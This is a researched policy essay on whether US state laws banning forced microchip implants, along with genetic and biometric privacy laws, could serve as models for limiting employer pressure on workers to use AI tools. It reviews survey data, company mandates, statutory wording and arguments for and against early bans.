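# Early bans on coerced technology at work as a model for governing workplace AI

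## Pressured use of AI at work and the laws that might serve as a model

Several legislatures have forbidden employers to press a particular technology on their workers. Wisconsin did so for microchip implants in 2006, when almost no employer had tried them. In 2008, the US Congress barred employers from asking workers for genetic information before many had begun to. Such anticipatory bans forbid a practice before it is common, on the ground that it is easier to stop then.

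AI tools reach workers differently, because most workers are free on paper to decline them. Those who decline may get a lower rating, miss a promotion, or lose the hours a colleague saves by using the tool. If a state can forbid employers to ask for an implant, can it also forbid them to ask staff to use AI that is formally optional?

The question here mainly concerns AI tool mandates, which are employers' orders or policies that workers use AI in their own work, for example by writing code with an assistant or drafting letters with a chatbot. Workplace AI also includes monitoring AI, which employers use to observe, score or draw conclusions about workers. Most existing laws, including the state laws of 2025 and 2026, deal with monitoring. The older statutes on body-linked technology (implants, fingerprint scanners, genetic tests and anything else that enters the body or reads it) also concern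 something an employer does to a worker. A tool mandate takes nothing from the body, and management normally chooses the tools of the job. Workers have no statutory right to refuse to use a spreadsheet, for example. Mandates and monitoring overlap when an employer counts how often each person opens the chatbot, because it is then monitoring staff to enforce a mandate.

The consequences of refusing also matter. Adoption is coerced when workers take up a technology because their employer threatens those who refuse, for example with dismissal or loss of pay. It is pressured when the technology is officially voluntary but ratings, workload, lost rewards or a manager's request make it hard to refuse. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between the two, and in practice employers' methods form a continuum.

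### From dismissal to competition

The bluntest method is to fire people who refuse. In August 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, described on a podcast how he had given engineers until the end of the week to start using AI coding assistants, and had then fired some who had not done so and had no good reason. Puri (2026), in *Tech CEO Replaced 80% of Staff After Workers Refused to Embrace AI*, told of a larger purge at the software company IgniteTech, which replaced 80% of its workforce over resistance to AI. (Most of that turnover dates from 2023 and early 2024.)

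It is hard to say how often this happens. CXM's *Majority of U.S. Companies Now Require AI Use, Survey Finds* reports a poll of 1,295 US business leaders in which 58% said their company requires AI use, and one in ten of those admitted to firing people who refused. That is about 6% of the companies polled, and the figure comes from a vendor of AI résumé software. SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, surveyed 5,875 workers in March and April 2026, and 15% said their workplace used negative consequences of some kind to get people to adopt AI. This was the least common tactic on SHRM's list. It is unclear from SHRM's wording whether the 15% refers to all workers or only to those whose employer has introduced AI.

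Human Resources Director's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* (2026) presents Gallup polling data showing that people who do not use AI are significantly more likely to lose their jobs in layoffs, most of all in tech. The headline overstates this finding, because non-users hold different jobs from users, and a firm may cut those jobs for reasons unrelated to anyone's refusal to use AI.

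Some employers keep workers who refuse to use AI but give them lower ratings. In November 2025 Meta told its staff that "AI-driven impact" would become a formal criterion in performance reviews from 2026, for marketers as well as engineers, according to State of AI's *The 2026 Talent Review*. Google's managers began telling employees something similar in February 2026, and The AI Report's *Google Integrates AI Usage into Employee Performance Reviews Across All Departments* lists sales and strategy teams among those affected. Both accounts are second-hand, but they fit what consultants describe. Korn Ferry's *Use AI on the Job—Or Else* describes firms tying AI use directly to promotions and pay rises, and adds that reviewers often look at whether workers improved a workflow, not just whether they opened the tool. A law could plausibly forbid employers to grade workers on whether they opened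 the tool, but forbidding them to grade the improved workflow would be much harder, since that is close to grading the work. In SHRM's survey, 36% of AI users said their managers often or very often bring up AI's capabilities when discussing productivity expectations.

Some workplaces require staff to use a set number of tokens (the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use) or to log a certain amount of time on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). The Post also spoke to Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University, who has found that mandates may raise productivity in the short term, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and look for ways to meet the requirement mindlessly.

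*When Less Is More* (2026) examines records from a firm that set a demanding AI-use target and then relaxed it. The researchers could read the queries as well as count them, so they could separate ordinary work from repeated or off-task queries that might serve only to fill a quota. When the firm lowered the target, employees used AI less and the mix of their queries changed. At least some of the earlier use was therefore due to the target rather than the tool's merits.

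Employers also use rewards to push workers to use AI. *Companies Are Starting to Enforce AI Use*, by aixfiles, reports that the consulting firm Accenture now requires AI adoption for promotion and is parting with employees who resist. Cash incentives and competitions are less common than training, but 64% and 62%, respectively, of the workers who had seen them told SHRM they were effective. Effective rewards are a problem for anyone drafting a law in this area, because an employee who misses a promotion for not using AI has lost a reward but may see little difference between that and a penalty.

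Pressure can also come from workload. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that using AI was now a baseline expectation and that teams would have to show why AI could not do the job before asking for more people. Under such a rule, a team that avoids AI ends up short-handed. Half of the workers in SHRM's survey said AI tools had raised performance expectations, and 54% said the pace of work had increased, though these figures seem to cover only people who already use AI. Among directors and more senior staff, 70% reported raised expectations, compared with 35% of individual contributors, so the pressure does not fall only on junior workers.

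The Shopify policy has lasted. Eighteen months after the memo, *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) still listed it first among examples of employers pushing AI, ahead of Amazon, which urges its software engineers to adopt AI when it is useful. Coinbase's order set a single deadline, which has passed.

An employer can avoid the argument by building AI into the process until there is no other way to do the work. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports an interview with a senior recruiter whose team trains every newcomer to use its bots. An AI agent picks out about 15% of applicants, and the recruiter passes them on to interview "almost blindly". A newcomer who declined to use the agent would presumably have to redo the first cut by hand. In a poll by Omni Calculator, a calculator website, 22% of workers said they had official AI tools that they were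 expected to use. That is probably an upper bound on the share who face this kind of pressure, since an employer can expect workers to use a tool and still let them work the old way.

Finally, colleagues put pressure on each other even when employers do nothing. Dennis Stolle of the American Psychological Association told the National Academies that in spring 2025 the association found about one in five workers felt pressure from their employers to use AI, while about three in ten worried about falling behind if they did not. In the association's 2026 survey, 37% worried about falling behind their colleagues, Osmonbekov reported. Entry-level and early-career workers feel the most pressure to use AI, with 45% reporting it to SHRM. Asked where the pressure came from, 38% of workers named leadership and 36% their direct manager, but 37% said it came from themselves, which a law addressed to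 employers can do little about.

### How common are outright mandates?

Estimates of how common required AI use is run from 6% to 58%, and most of the gap comes from what the pollsters counted. The low figure is from Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026*, a survey of 2,078 US workers, of whom 6% said they had to use AI and 2% said they were not allowed to. The high figure, which CXM relayed from business leaders, is a share of companies, not workers. It includes the 34% of companies that require AI only in certain positions, so a firm that requires it only of its programmers counts the same as one that requires it of everyone.

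The workers' figure may be too high. It appears to come from a survey that Founder Reports ran in April 2026 on Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take surveys. In that survey, 89% said they had used AI for work in some capacity. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, based on a random sample of US employees, reports that 53% use AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026. The questions differ, but a panel with so many AI users probably overstates the share of workers required to use AI, if it errs at all. A single-digit percentage seems a better guess for the share under an explicit order.

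The answer depends a good deal on the wording, though. Only 6% say AI use is "required", while 22% say it is "expected". In the Omni Calculator poll, another 26% said that leadership strongly encourages AI without making it mandatory, and 56% said that AI is allowed but no one pushes it. The Pew Research Center's *Workers’ experience with AI chatbots in their jobs* recorded a similar share in October 2024, when half of workers said their employer neither encouraged nor discouraged chatbots.

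Gallup's numbers count against the bleakest account of the situation. They show that 49% of employees work for organisations that have brought in AI, but only 32% of employees use it a few times a week or more. Many people evidently leave the tools alone and keep their jobs. Fortune (2026) reported in April that about a quarter of non-users with AI available at work said they had used it there and did not find it helpful. The story also describes a contract administrator in Maryland who uses AI weekly for mundane tasks but makes her own PowerPoint slides, because she spent time learning to do it well.

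In a survey of more than 18,000 US workers, Gallup and its partners found that 37% had some or a lot of influence over new technology at their workplace, while 71% thought that they and their coworkers should have that much.

### What people under pressure describe

Surveys can count people who feel pressed but say little about what the pressure consists of. Two interview studies go further.

In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) examined why people keep using language models, the systems behind chatbots, when they distrust them. Between May and September 2025, they interviewed 36 graduate student workers at one large US research university for an hour each. All but one used language models. Thirty-five named made-up output as a risk, and 28 named relying on the models too much. Twenty-two had stopped using them for some tasks but still used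 them for others.

When asked, in effect, why they carried on, 29 cited efficiency, 17 cited their institution's demands, and 15 said everyone else was doing it. One student normally avoided using language models for brainstorming, but used one once when exhausted and out of time in a job that allowed no break. Another attributed their use to the market, in words that became the study's title. Nine of the 15 students who had learned English as a foreign language said the tool helped them compete with native speakers, which makes it both a benefit and a source of pressure.

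Viana and colleagues conclude that these students live under a "coerced-use regime" in which the tool is mandatory, but their interviews support only the weaker claim that students adopted it under fairly diffuse pressure. Fewer than half of the students mentioned institutional demand, and one student's lab had recently forbidden language models for writing and data entry. The accounts quoted at most length involve an impossible workload and a crowded job market, and neither includes a threat against the student for refusing. Two researchers agreed on the coding through discussion, so there is no measure of how far they would have agreed independently. The reasons students gave interviewers for breaking their own rules may also be excuses as much as causes.

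The recruiters' situation is closer to ordinary employment. Between September and December 2025, Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 people in the United States who hire staff, for about an hour each. They found 19 of them by approaching 560 people through LinkedIn, and the other three through acquaintances and referrals. Pressure to use AI came from several sides. One recruiter said the company was asking them to use it. At another's firm, using AI to be more productive was about to become a corporate goal for every department. Recruiters also saw colleagues closing cases faster. Job applicants had started using AI too, and sent so many polished but often irrelevant applications that recruiters needed AI to filter them. Participants reported only marginal gains in efficiency.

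The applicants' part in the pressure to use AI is the most interesting for a lawmaker, because recruiters would face the flood of applications even if their employer had never mentioned AI. A rule against employer pressure would not help them.

The study included only people who already used generative AI, so it cannot show how many recruiters decline to use it or what happens to those who do. Three participants withheld details because of company policy. Judging by their job titles, six of the 22 participants were directors or higher, including a chief executive, and the starkest statements about having no choice came from this group. One of them, a director of recruitment, said that companies not using AI are "gonna die". The pressure to adopt AI that these senior participants describe is partly pressure they pass on to others.

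In *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), workers at technology companies also report growing pressure to adopt generative AI. They add that they get very little guidance on how to use it properly, so each person has to work it out alone.

### What a worker can do now

US law gives private-sector workers no general right to refuse to use a lawful tool. The only grounds for refusal known to have worked are religious. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs, including non-theistic ones, unless doing so would cause the business undue hardship. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling made undue hardship harder to prove by requiring employers to show substantial costs, not just minor inconvenience.

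In August 2026, David Durman, an administrator at the University of Kentucky and a Humanist for 30 years, asked for an exemption from using AI, as Osmonbekov reported, and he received it on 25 September. The university had not ordered anyone to use AI, but Durman wanted an exemption before it did. Erin Maus, a software engineer and Unitarian Universalist, had obtained one at a tech company in May. Nugent (2026), in *The right to not use AI at work*, points out that both employers agreed to the request, so neither case sets a precedent. This route is also closed to most of the people in the surveys. Finding the tool unhelpful or wanting to maintain a skill is a personal preference, which Title VII does not protect.

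### Three designs for a law

A legislature that wanted to go further could borrow from three designs.

A prohibition bars a practice whatever the worker says about it. The strictest version, a request ban, forbids the employer even to ask, so no one has to prove coercion. Under the federal lie detector law, for example, covered employers may not require, request or even suggest a test, with some exceptions. Applied to AI, a request ban would stop a manager from suggesting a chatbot to a worker who might welcome it. The chief executive in the study by Surati and colleagues had such a coworker, who was pressing her for access to ChatGPT.

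A consent requirement leaves the practice lawful as long as the worker first agrees in a set form. The Illinois biometric law, for example, requires employers to get a written release, or signed consent, before collecting a fingerprint or face scan. Such a rule ensures that workers know about the practice, but it may not let them refuse, since Illinois allows employers to make signing the release a condition of the job.

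A limit on data use lets an employer keep information but restricts what it may do with it. The federal genetic law not only bans employers from requesting workers' genetic information but also forbids them to use any they obtain in decisions about hiring, firing or pay. A similar rule for AI would let a company log chatbot use for billing or security but not use the log in performance reviews. Of the three kinds of rule, this one most directly addresses what Meta and Google are doing, though it would not address pressure from workload or competition.

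Any of these designs also needs someone to enforce it. A public agency can investigate and bring cases, but it has to choose among complaints. Some laws rely on state lawyers to seek fines. Others give workers a private right of action, which lets them sue without waiting for an agency. That right is most useful when the law also provides statutory damages, a fixed sum the employer owes for each violation even if the worker can't prove a loss. In Illinois the sum is $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Statutory damages would matter a great deal for AI tools, because a worker whose manager pushed them into using a chatbot would struggle to put a dollar figure on the harm.

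Of the laws below, only the two on implants and the one on genetic information were passed before the practices they targeted became common. Whether a law on AI tools would also be early depends on what it banned. More than half of US employees already use AI at work at least occasionally, and pressure to use it is widespread, so a ban on pressure would come late, as the lie detector law did. Explicit orders still seem to reach only a small minority of workers, so a ban on those alone could count as early.

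| Year | Law | Technology | What it forbids | Who enforces it | Already common? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | US Employee Polygraph Protection Act | Lie detectors | Most private employers may not require, request or suggest a test | Department of Labor; workers can sue | Yes |
| 2006 | Wisconsin implant law | Microchip implants | Requiring anyone to have an implant | The state, through fines | No |
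| 2007 | California implant law | Microchip implants | Requiring, coercing or compelling anyone to have an implant | The person affected can sue | No |
| 2008 | US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act | Genetic tests | Requesting, requiring or buying genetic information, with exceptions, and using it in job decisions | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; workers can sue after filing a charge with it | No, a few known cases |
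| 2008 | Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Fingerprint, face and similar scans | Collecting the data without a written release | Anyone affected can sue | Spreading |
| 2024 | EU AI Act | AI that infers emotions | Using it on people at work, except for medical or safety reasons | National authorities | In some use, for example in call centres |

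## The case for banning pressure early: microchip implant laws

A microchip implant is a radio tag the size of a grain of rice that sits under the skin, usually between the thumb and index finger. The workplace kind has no battery, so a nearby reader's signal powers it, and the chip sends back an identifying number. The employer's system then unlocks a door, logs the person in or charges a snack to their account. A smart badge can already do most of this, as Wasbin points out in *Examining the Legality of Employee Microchipping*, and the main difference is that workers can take a badge off.

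A few organisations had tried implants on their staff by the mid-2000s. Rodriguez's *Chipping in at Work* (2019) recounts that in 2004 Mexico's attorney general and about 160 people in the same office received chips that let them into secure areas. Early in 2006 CityWatcher.com, a surveillance company in Ohio, chipped some employees with their permission. That May, Wisconsin became the first state to ban forced implants. The core of the Wisconsin Legislature's *2005 Wisconsin Act 482* (2006) is one sentence: "No person may require an individual to undergo the implanting of a microchip." Computerwoche's *Wisconsin law bars forced RFID implants* reports that the act's sponsor, Marlin Schneider, knew of no case of a forced implant but hoped other states would follow. Thirteen states have since done so.

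### Why legislate before anyone has done it?

The political argument for an early ban is that it is easiest to pass while no employer has invested in the practice. Stephen Meeks, who sponsored Arkansas's 2019 law, wanted to set ground rules "before the technology comes to our state" (quoted in HR Professionals Magazine, *Microchip Implantation of Employees*, 2019).

Alabama comes close to a test of this. In 2023 its House voted 104 to 0 to make requiring implants a felony. During the debate, Ritchie Whorton complained that business interests had blocked his bill to stop employers requiring vaccines, and asked where they were this time (Alabama Today, *House passed legislation banning employers from requiring that employers be microchipped*, 2023). Both bills concerned what an employer may put into a worker's body, but some employers did require vaccines, whereas the chip bill's sponsors knew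 of no business in the state that chipped its staff (Alabama Public Radio, 2023).

Votes elsewhere have been just as lopsided, with 96 to 0 in Indiana, 138 to 1 in the Maryland House, and 87 to 6 and 48 to 0 in Washington's two chambers. Even so, passing a law early is not always easy. A 2017 Nevada bill got a hearing but no vote (KNPR, 2019), and a Wyoming bill failed in 2023, partly because lawmakers doubted anyone needed it. Alabama's sponsor could not name an opponent but still had to work hard to get the bill to the floor. Legislatures are short of time and can easily postpone a bill that addresses a harm nobody has suffered.

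The British scholar David Collingridge gave the general version of the argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, firms have built their operations around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge presented this as a dilemma. Supporters of implant laws choose to act early, and argue that in this case acting without knowing the harm does little damage.

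*Stop Before It Starts* (Gonzalez, 2021) makes the fullest case for banning pressure early. Most people now dislike the idea of chipping workers, but opinion could change fairly quickly, and employers are always looking for efficiencies. Rodriguez quotes Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, predicting how this might happen. First, most employees agree to a convenient chip, and having one becomes a workplace expectation. The next version adds some tracking. Eventually employers expect staff to carry an implant that monitors them constantly, even outside work. No one needs to issue an order at any stage, so a legislature that waits for one may wait too long. This part of the argument is the most relevant to AI tools, which many workplaces already expect staff to use without a formal mandate.

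Gonzalez's best evidence that protections can give way quickly comes from the pandemic. Under US disability law, an employer normally needed a reason to suspect a particular worker of being unfit or dangerous before requiring a medical examination. In March 2020 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law, declared that COVID-19 met the statute's test of a "direct threat". Employers could then take everyone's temperature and test everyone for the virus. Gonzalez asks whether convenience might one day override bodily privacy as safety had just done. The comparison is loose, since getting through a door faster is far less urgent than controlling a pandemic. The episode also shows that having a law in place is not enough. The disability law was 30 years old, but it allowed the testing because Congress had written in exceptions for business necessity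 and threats to safety. A flat ban on required implants leaves less room for such exceptions.

A ban on compulsion addresses Collingridge's worry about ignorance because volunteers can still show whether the technology is useful. Wasbin tests this kind of ban with the Proactionary Principle, a set of rules that the futurist Max More designed to favour innovation. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction and counts the benefits that would be lost. Wasbin concludes that banning all workplace chips would fail the test but banning compulsory ones would pass. Badges collect nearly the same data, so employers would lose little, while workers would avoid the stress of a tracker they could not take off.

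The evidence for that stress is thin. Wasbin concedes that there are too few studies of how implants affect workers' health and relies on research into other kinds of monitoring. More's principle also allows restrictions only where the harm is probable and severe, and in 2019 it was hard to call compulsory chipping probable. Wasbin's argument therefore depends on the ban having few drawbacks. That would be harder to show for a ban on pressuring staff to use AI tools, because employers might lose a lot from it.

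### A line that needs no proof of coercion

Most US employees work at will, so an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason or none. Wasbin explains that this makes a law against coercion hard to enforce. If a worker declines a chip and later loses a promotion, the employer can say the worker was inefficient or not a team player. The worker will struggle to prove the real reason unless someone wrote it down.

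A ban on requests avoids much of the difficulty of proving coercion, because the worker only has to show that the employer asked. Brianna Thomas, who has a background in labour standards, is the legislator behind Washington's law. She defended its ban on requests by telling Gioino (2026), in *Washington state wants to keep employers from microchipping workers*, that letting an employer start the conversation "also leaves the door open to coercion".

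Another Washington legislator, Joel McEntire, called this an overreaction and objected that the bill prohibited both managers and employees from discussing implants. But the enacted text restricts only employers, so workers can still raise the subject. It forbids an employer to "request" an implant, which may not cover a manager who only describes the technology. Thomas said the law would stop a boss from starting the conversation, but a court would have to decide when talking about implants amounts to requesting one.

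Without a special statute, workers would have to depend on general law. Gonzalez thinks the common law of privacy, which judges have developed case by case, is too ambiguous to rely on. Religious discrimination law is more reliable. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld a jury's verdict for an employee of the coal company Consol Energy who had refused to use a hand scanner because he believed it was connected with the Mark of the Beast in the Book of Revelation. The company had let two workers with hand injuries type in their personnel numbers instead, and it admitted that doing the same for him would have cost nothing. Gonzalez expects religious objectors to implants to do equally well, but this law would not protect workers who object for other reasons.

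### The body as off limits

Some supporters would object to required implants even if coercion were easy to prove. The Washington act states that "decisions about a person's body belong to the individual", and that employers should compete for staff through wages, benefits and working conditions. On this view, an employer should not bargain over a worker's body, even if it offers good pay.

The idea has attracted unusual allies. Thomas linked the bill to reproductive justice and gender-affirming care, while Whorton linked Alabama's bill to refusing vaccines. In Maryland, the Libertarian Party and the American Civil Liberties Union supported the same measure, according to the ACLU of Maryland's *HB 1101 / SB 944* (2018). Of the arguments for a ban, this one would be the least useful for a law on AI tools.

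### From "require" to "request"

The fourteen state laws differ most in what they forbid an employer to do.

| What the law forbids | States |
|---|---|
| Requiring an implant | Wisconsin (2006); Missouri, North Dakota and Oklahoma (all by 2008); Alabama (2023) |
| Requiring an implant as a condition of employment | Nevada (2019); Montana (2019), which also sets rules for voluntary implants |
| Requiring, coercing or compelling | California (2007); Utah (2011); Maryland (2018); New Hampshire (2018) |
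| Requiring an implant, or tying pay or advancement to one | Arkansas (2019); Indiana (2020) |
| Requesting, requiring or coercing | Washington (2026) |

Missouri's law says employers may not require a chip "for any reason", but it does not mention rewards or pressure, so it may not cover them. *Chipping Employees* (2017), a review of the five earliest statutes by the law firm Seyfarth, found that none prohibited voluntary chipping. The Wisconsin company Three Square Market could therefore legally offer its staff chips in 2017, eleven years after the state passed its ban.

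California had already gone further. Its statute defines "require, coerce, or compel" to include threats, retaliation, and making a job, promotion or other benefit depend on consent. The definition also covers any other means that would lead a reasonable person "of ordinary susceptibilities" to give in when they otherwise would not. A company that let only chipped staff become supervisors would probably comply with Missouri's law, because no one has to have a chip, but it would plainly break California's. New Hampshire copied the definition almost word for word in 2018, and Maryland's is very close.

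Arkansas's law lists the pressures it bans. Employers may not ask job applicants whether they would accept a chip. If an employee declines one, the employer may not coerce them, create a hostile work environment for them, withhold advancement or a raise, or dismiss them. Employers now use several of the same pressures to get workers to use AI tools, so Arkansas's law is a more useful model than Wisconsin's, which is a single sentence.

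Arkansas also regulates implants that workers agree to. The worker must consent in writing and can withdraw consent at any time, after which the chip must be removed within 30 days. The employer pays for the implant, its removal and any resulting injury, and must disclose how it will use the data. The Washington Times (2019) suggested that these costs might make employers reconsider offering chips at all.

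Indiana's law, passed the following year, bars employers from making a particular position, extra pay or other benefits conditional on accepting a device. It also protects people who refuse. The National Law Review contrasts this with Missouri's statute, which only stops employers from requiring an implant.

Nevada's law does not ban voluntary chipping, although several accounts call it the strictest because they say it does. These include the Carnegie Council's *The Rise of Preemptive Bans on Human Microchip Implants* (2024) and the Tacoma Daily Index's *Businesses can’t require microchip implants for workers under new WA law* (2026). The sponsor, Assemblyman Daly, wanted an "absolute prohibition", as the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevada lawmakers once again consider microchip ban* reported, and the accounts match an early draft that made it unlawful to set up or join a voluntary programme.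 In May 2019 the Senate's judiciary committee proposed deleting those clauses in the Nevada Legislature's *Senate Amendment No. 767 to Assembly Bill No. 226* (2019), and the final law does not include them.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 226* (2019), as enacted, forbids employers to require an implant as a condition of employment but expressly lets people choose one voluntarily. It defines "voluntarily" as "without an incentive or other inducement". Gonzalez reads this as allowing chips only where the employer offers nothing in return. That may be what the legislature meant, but the offence is still defined as requiring an implant as a condition of employment. An employer who paid a $500 bonus to chipped staff would lose the protection for voluntary implants but might not have committed the offence.

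Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2303* (2026), employers may not "request, require, or coerce" an employee or job applicant to have a microchip implanted. The governor signed the bill on 11 March 2026, and it took effect on 11 June. Because the law covers requests, an email inviting staff to sign up for chips is probably unlawful in Washington even if it carries no pressure, whereas Arkansas would allow such an email. A Minnesota bill of the same year uses the same three verbs, according to LexisNexis' *Washington Joins States Limiting Employer-Mandated Worker Microchipping* (2026), and an Oklahoma bill would go much further by creating a general right to refuse manufactured products.

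Washington's ban on requests is the strictest wording so far, but its law is otherwise less detailed than some older ones. It leaves "coerce" undefined, while California's law defines it at length. It does not mention incentives, and unlike Indiana's law, it has no separate rule protecting people who refuse. A manager who asks for volunteers breaks the law by asking, but if the manager never asks and quietly promotes people who already have chips, a worker again has to prove a motive.

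Published counts of the states with such laws differ. LexisNexis found at least 11 before Washington. The Carnegie Council counted 13, but its list omits Maryland and includes Mississippi, where the bill died in committee in March 2024, according to LegiScan's *MS SB2088* (2024). Gioino's list has the same two errors, but the article's description of Washington as the 14th state is correct because they cancel out.

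It is unclear whether Maryland's law covers private employers. The statute, reproduced in Justia's *Subcutaneous Implanting of an Identification Device* (2021), applies to "a person or an agent, a representative, or a designee of the State". The law binds private employers if "a person" stands alone, but only people acting for government if "of the State" also modifies "a person". The ACLU of Maryland described it in the second, narrower way. Government Technology's *Maryland Lawmaker Takes Aim at Mandatory Microchipping* reported that the bill would cover employers as well as the state, and Wasbin also treats it as protecting employees generally. On the narrow reading, 12 states had laws covering private employers before Washington did.

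### What counts as a microchip

Washington's act defines a microchip as a "product, device, or technology" implanted beneath the skin. The chip must contain "a unique identification number and personal information" that an external scanner can read without breaking the skin. The act excludes medical devices that transmit only the information needed for a person's care, and anything attached to the skin temporarily by an adhesive strip or bracelet.

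The law therefore does not cover wearables. Gioino gives the example of a wristband that Seattle-based Amazon patented in 2017 to nudge warehouse workers' hands in the most efficient direction. An employer in Washington could still require staff to wear such a band. Jessica Vitak, a University of Maryland researcher who welcomed the bill, said a bracelet would be less invasive but still questioned whether employees could choose not to be monitored that way. A bill in North Carolina's 2023–24 session specified that employers could still track workers' movements by noninvasive means, according to the UNC School of Government's *No Forced Microchip Implants for Employees*.

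The word "and" creates another gap. Read literally, the definition covers only chips that hold both a number and personal information, but some implants hold only a number. The VeriChip, which US regulators cleared for medical use in 2004, held a number, and the patient's details were kept in a separate database. An employer could argue that such a chip is not a microchip under the act. A court might well disagree, because the act's stated purpose is to protect workers from any form of compelled implantation. The drafters could have avoided the question. The New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1372* (2018) counts a "unique personal identifier" as personal information, so under that law the number alone is enough.

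Other definitions are much wider. Indiana's covers "any acoustic, optical, mechanical, electronic, medical, or molecular device" that a worker might have to swallow, inhale, have injected or otherwise take into the body. New Hampshire forbids requiring the "internal or external bodily possession" of an identification device. Read literally, that would include an ordinary radio key card on a lanyard, which legislators almost certainly did not mean to ban.

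If a capsule the size of a grain of rice is this hard to define, an AI tool will be harder to define, because it may be one feature of a program the employer already uses.

### What the law reviews wanted added

Three law-review articles from 2019 to 2021 reviewed the early statutes, and all of them thought a ban on requiring chips was too weak.

Rodriguez proposed that legislatures also bar employers from offering incentives for implants and from using a worker's implant status in any employment decision. He adapted a section of the federal genetic information law, replacing "genetic information" with "RFID microchip implant status". Under this wording, employers could not refuse to hire people, dismiss them, pay them differently or sort them into groups because of that status. This would protect workers both with and without chips. Rodriguez wanted the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission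 to handle complaints under any federal version, with compensatory and punitive damages available. He also suggested internal grievance procedures, or a tax on employers who offer chips.

Wasbin proposed a federal statute that would make the California and Maryland laws the national minimum. But he doubted that even these would help much, since an employer could still dismiss an at-will worker without giving a reason. He preferred the European Union's approach, under which consent does not count as free if a person cannot refuse without suffering for it.

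Gonzalez's proposal is the most detailed. He argues that the law should cover independent contractors, as Montana's does, and should stop employers from asking applicants about implants or demanding access to the data on a chip. Most important, in his view, no benefit or penalty should depend on having an implant. Workers who agree to one should do so in writing and be able to change their minds. Those who refuse or complain should be protected from retaliation and able to sue.

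Gonzalez also considered banning voluntary chips at work. US law already treats some rights as too important to sign away, such as the right to the minimum wage, and the right not to have an implant might belong in the same category. He did not recommend a complete ban for every state, because it might delay the discovery of any real benefits and could prove "unrealistic and unwise".

The articles disagree about whether implant laws should be uniform across states. Rodriguez feared that employers would need 51 different implant policies and that workers would not know their rights. Gonzalez wanted states to experiment and learn which rules worked best. State statutes now vary a great deal, but there have been hardly any cases involving employers to show which work best.

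### Penalties, and the lack of known violations

Under the Wisconsin law, an employer can forfeit up to $10,000, and each further day counts as a separate offence, so ten days could cost up to $100,000. In California the first penalty is also up to $10,000, but each further day adds no more than $1,000, so the same ten days would cost no more than about $20,000. Oklahoma leaves the fines to its health department. North Dakota and Utah make a violation a misdemeanour, and in Utah the person with the implant can also sue, according to Justia's *Implanting an electronic identification device* (2016).

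Nevada and Alabama make it a felony to require someone to have a microchip implant. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that Nevada's bill carried a sentence of up to five years in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both. Alabama's law closely resembles Nevada's and also specifically mentions people who sell insurance or bail bonds. Justia's *2024 Code of Alabama* (2024) shows that the law punishes requiring an implant but does not prohibit voluntary ones. A manager who orders a worker to have a chip therefore risks prison, but may commit no offence by making clear that promotions go to chipped staff. The heaviest penalties apply to direct orders, the crudest form of pressure and the one employers are least likely to use.

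Indiana and Washington rely on private lawsuits to enforce their laws. An Indiana worker can recover actual damages, costs and lawyers' fees. Washington adds punitive damages, which punish an employer beyond the worker's loss, and court orders to stop the practice. Washington's enacted text sets no fine and does not ban using implanted chips for management or surveillance, so an employer there may scan a chip that a worker obtained independently. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), however, lists both that ban and a minimum fine of $10,000 for a first offence and $20,000 for each later one.

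Washington's law also has no statutory damages. A worker whose manager asks them to get a chip, then drops the matter when they refuse, has a valid claim but almost no loss to recover. Punitive damages or lawyers' fees might still make a lawsuit worthwhile, but a fixed sum for each unlawful request would have given workers a much more certain reason to sue.

No US employer is known to have required an implant. Gonzalez knew of no such reports in 2021, and Gioino wrote in March 2026 that no American company required chips. With no known violations, prosecutors and workers have had little to take to court, so the laws provide almost no evidence about how well these remedies work.

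The lack of violations suggests that the bans have placed little burden on employers, since none is known to have had to abandon a compulsory programme. It does not show that the laws deterred anyone, because employers in states without a ban have not required chips either. It is also weak evidence about subtler pressure, because a worker who accepted a chip to please a manager would probably count as a volunteer, and in Wisconsin or Missouri the employer would have broken no law.

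## The case that early bans are needless or harmful

Sceptics argue that legislators should not have passed the implant laws, since there are no known violations. They also object that nobody can tell whether such laws work, that early rules deter useful technology, and that employers are entitled to choose the tools for the job.

### No one was doing it

On 1 March 2023, Wyoming's House rejected a ban on compulsory microchip implants by 32 votes to 28. The sponsor, Dan Laursen, wanted to act before any employer tried to require them. Dave Zwonitzer agreed that no employer should force a chip on anyone, but told the House it could write a better law "once we know what we're up against", according to the Powell Tribune's *Powell senator's bid to block mandatory microchips fails*. He tried to reduce the bill to a simple statement against compulsory chips, and when that failed, he voted against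 the bill.

Mike Yin had a sharper objection. Employers were already tracking workers through apps and other devices, and the bill expressly let them go on using "alternative, non-invasive technology". Yin asked why legislators would solve a problem that did not exist and leave alone one that did. His amendment to bar unreasonable tracking of any kind also failed. (The Carnegie Council puts the bill's defeat down to doubts about whether it complied with federal rules on animal microchips, but the local reporting gives more space to doubts about whether anyone needed it.)

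The best reply in the debate came from Barry Crago. He suspected that no one in Wyoming was chipping staff, but pointed out that a company doing so was unlikely to "show up to the Legislature and tell us about it" (Wolfson, 2023, *Wyoming Won't Stop Employers From Requiring Staff To Receive Microchips*). His point is fair, but the same reasoning would justify a law against almost anything.

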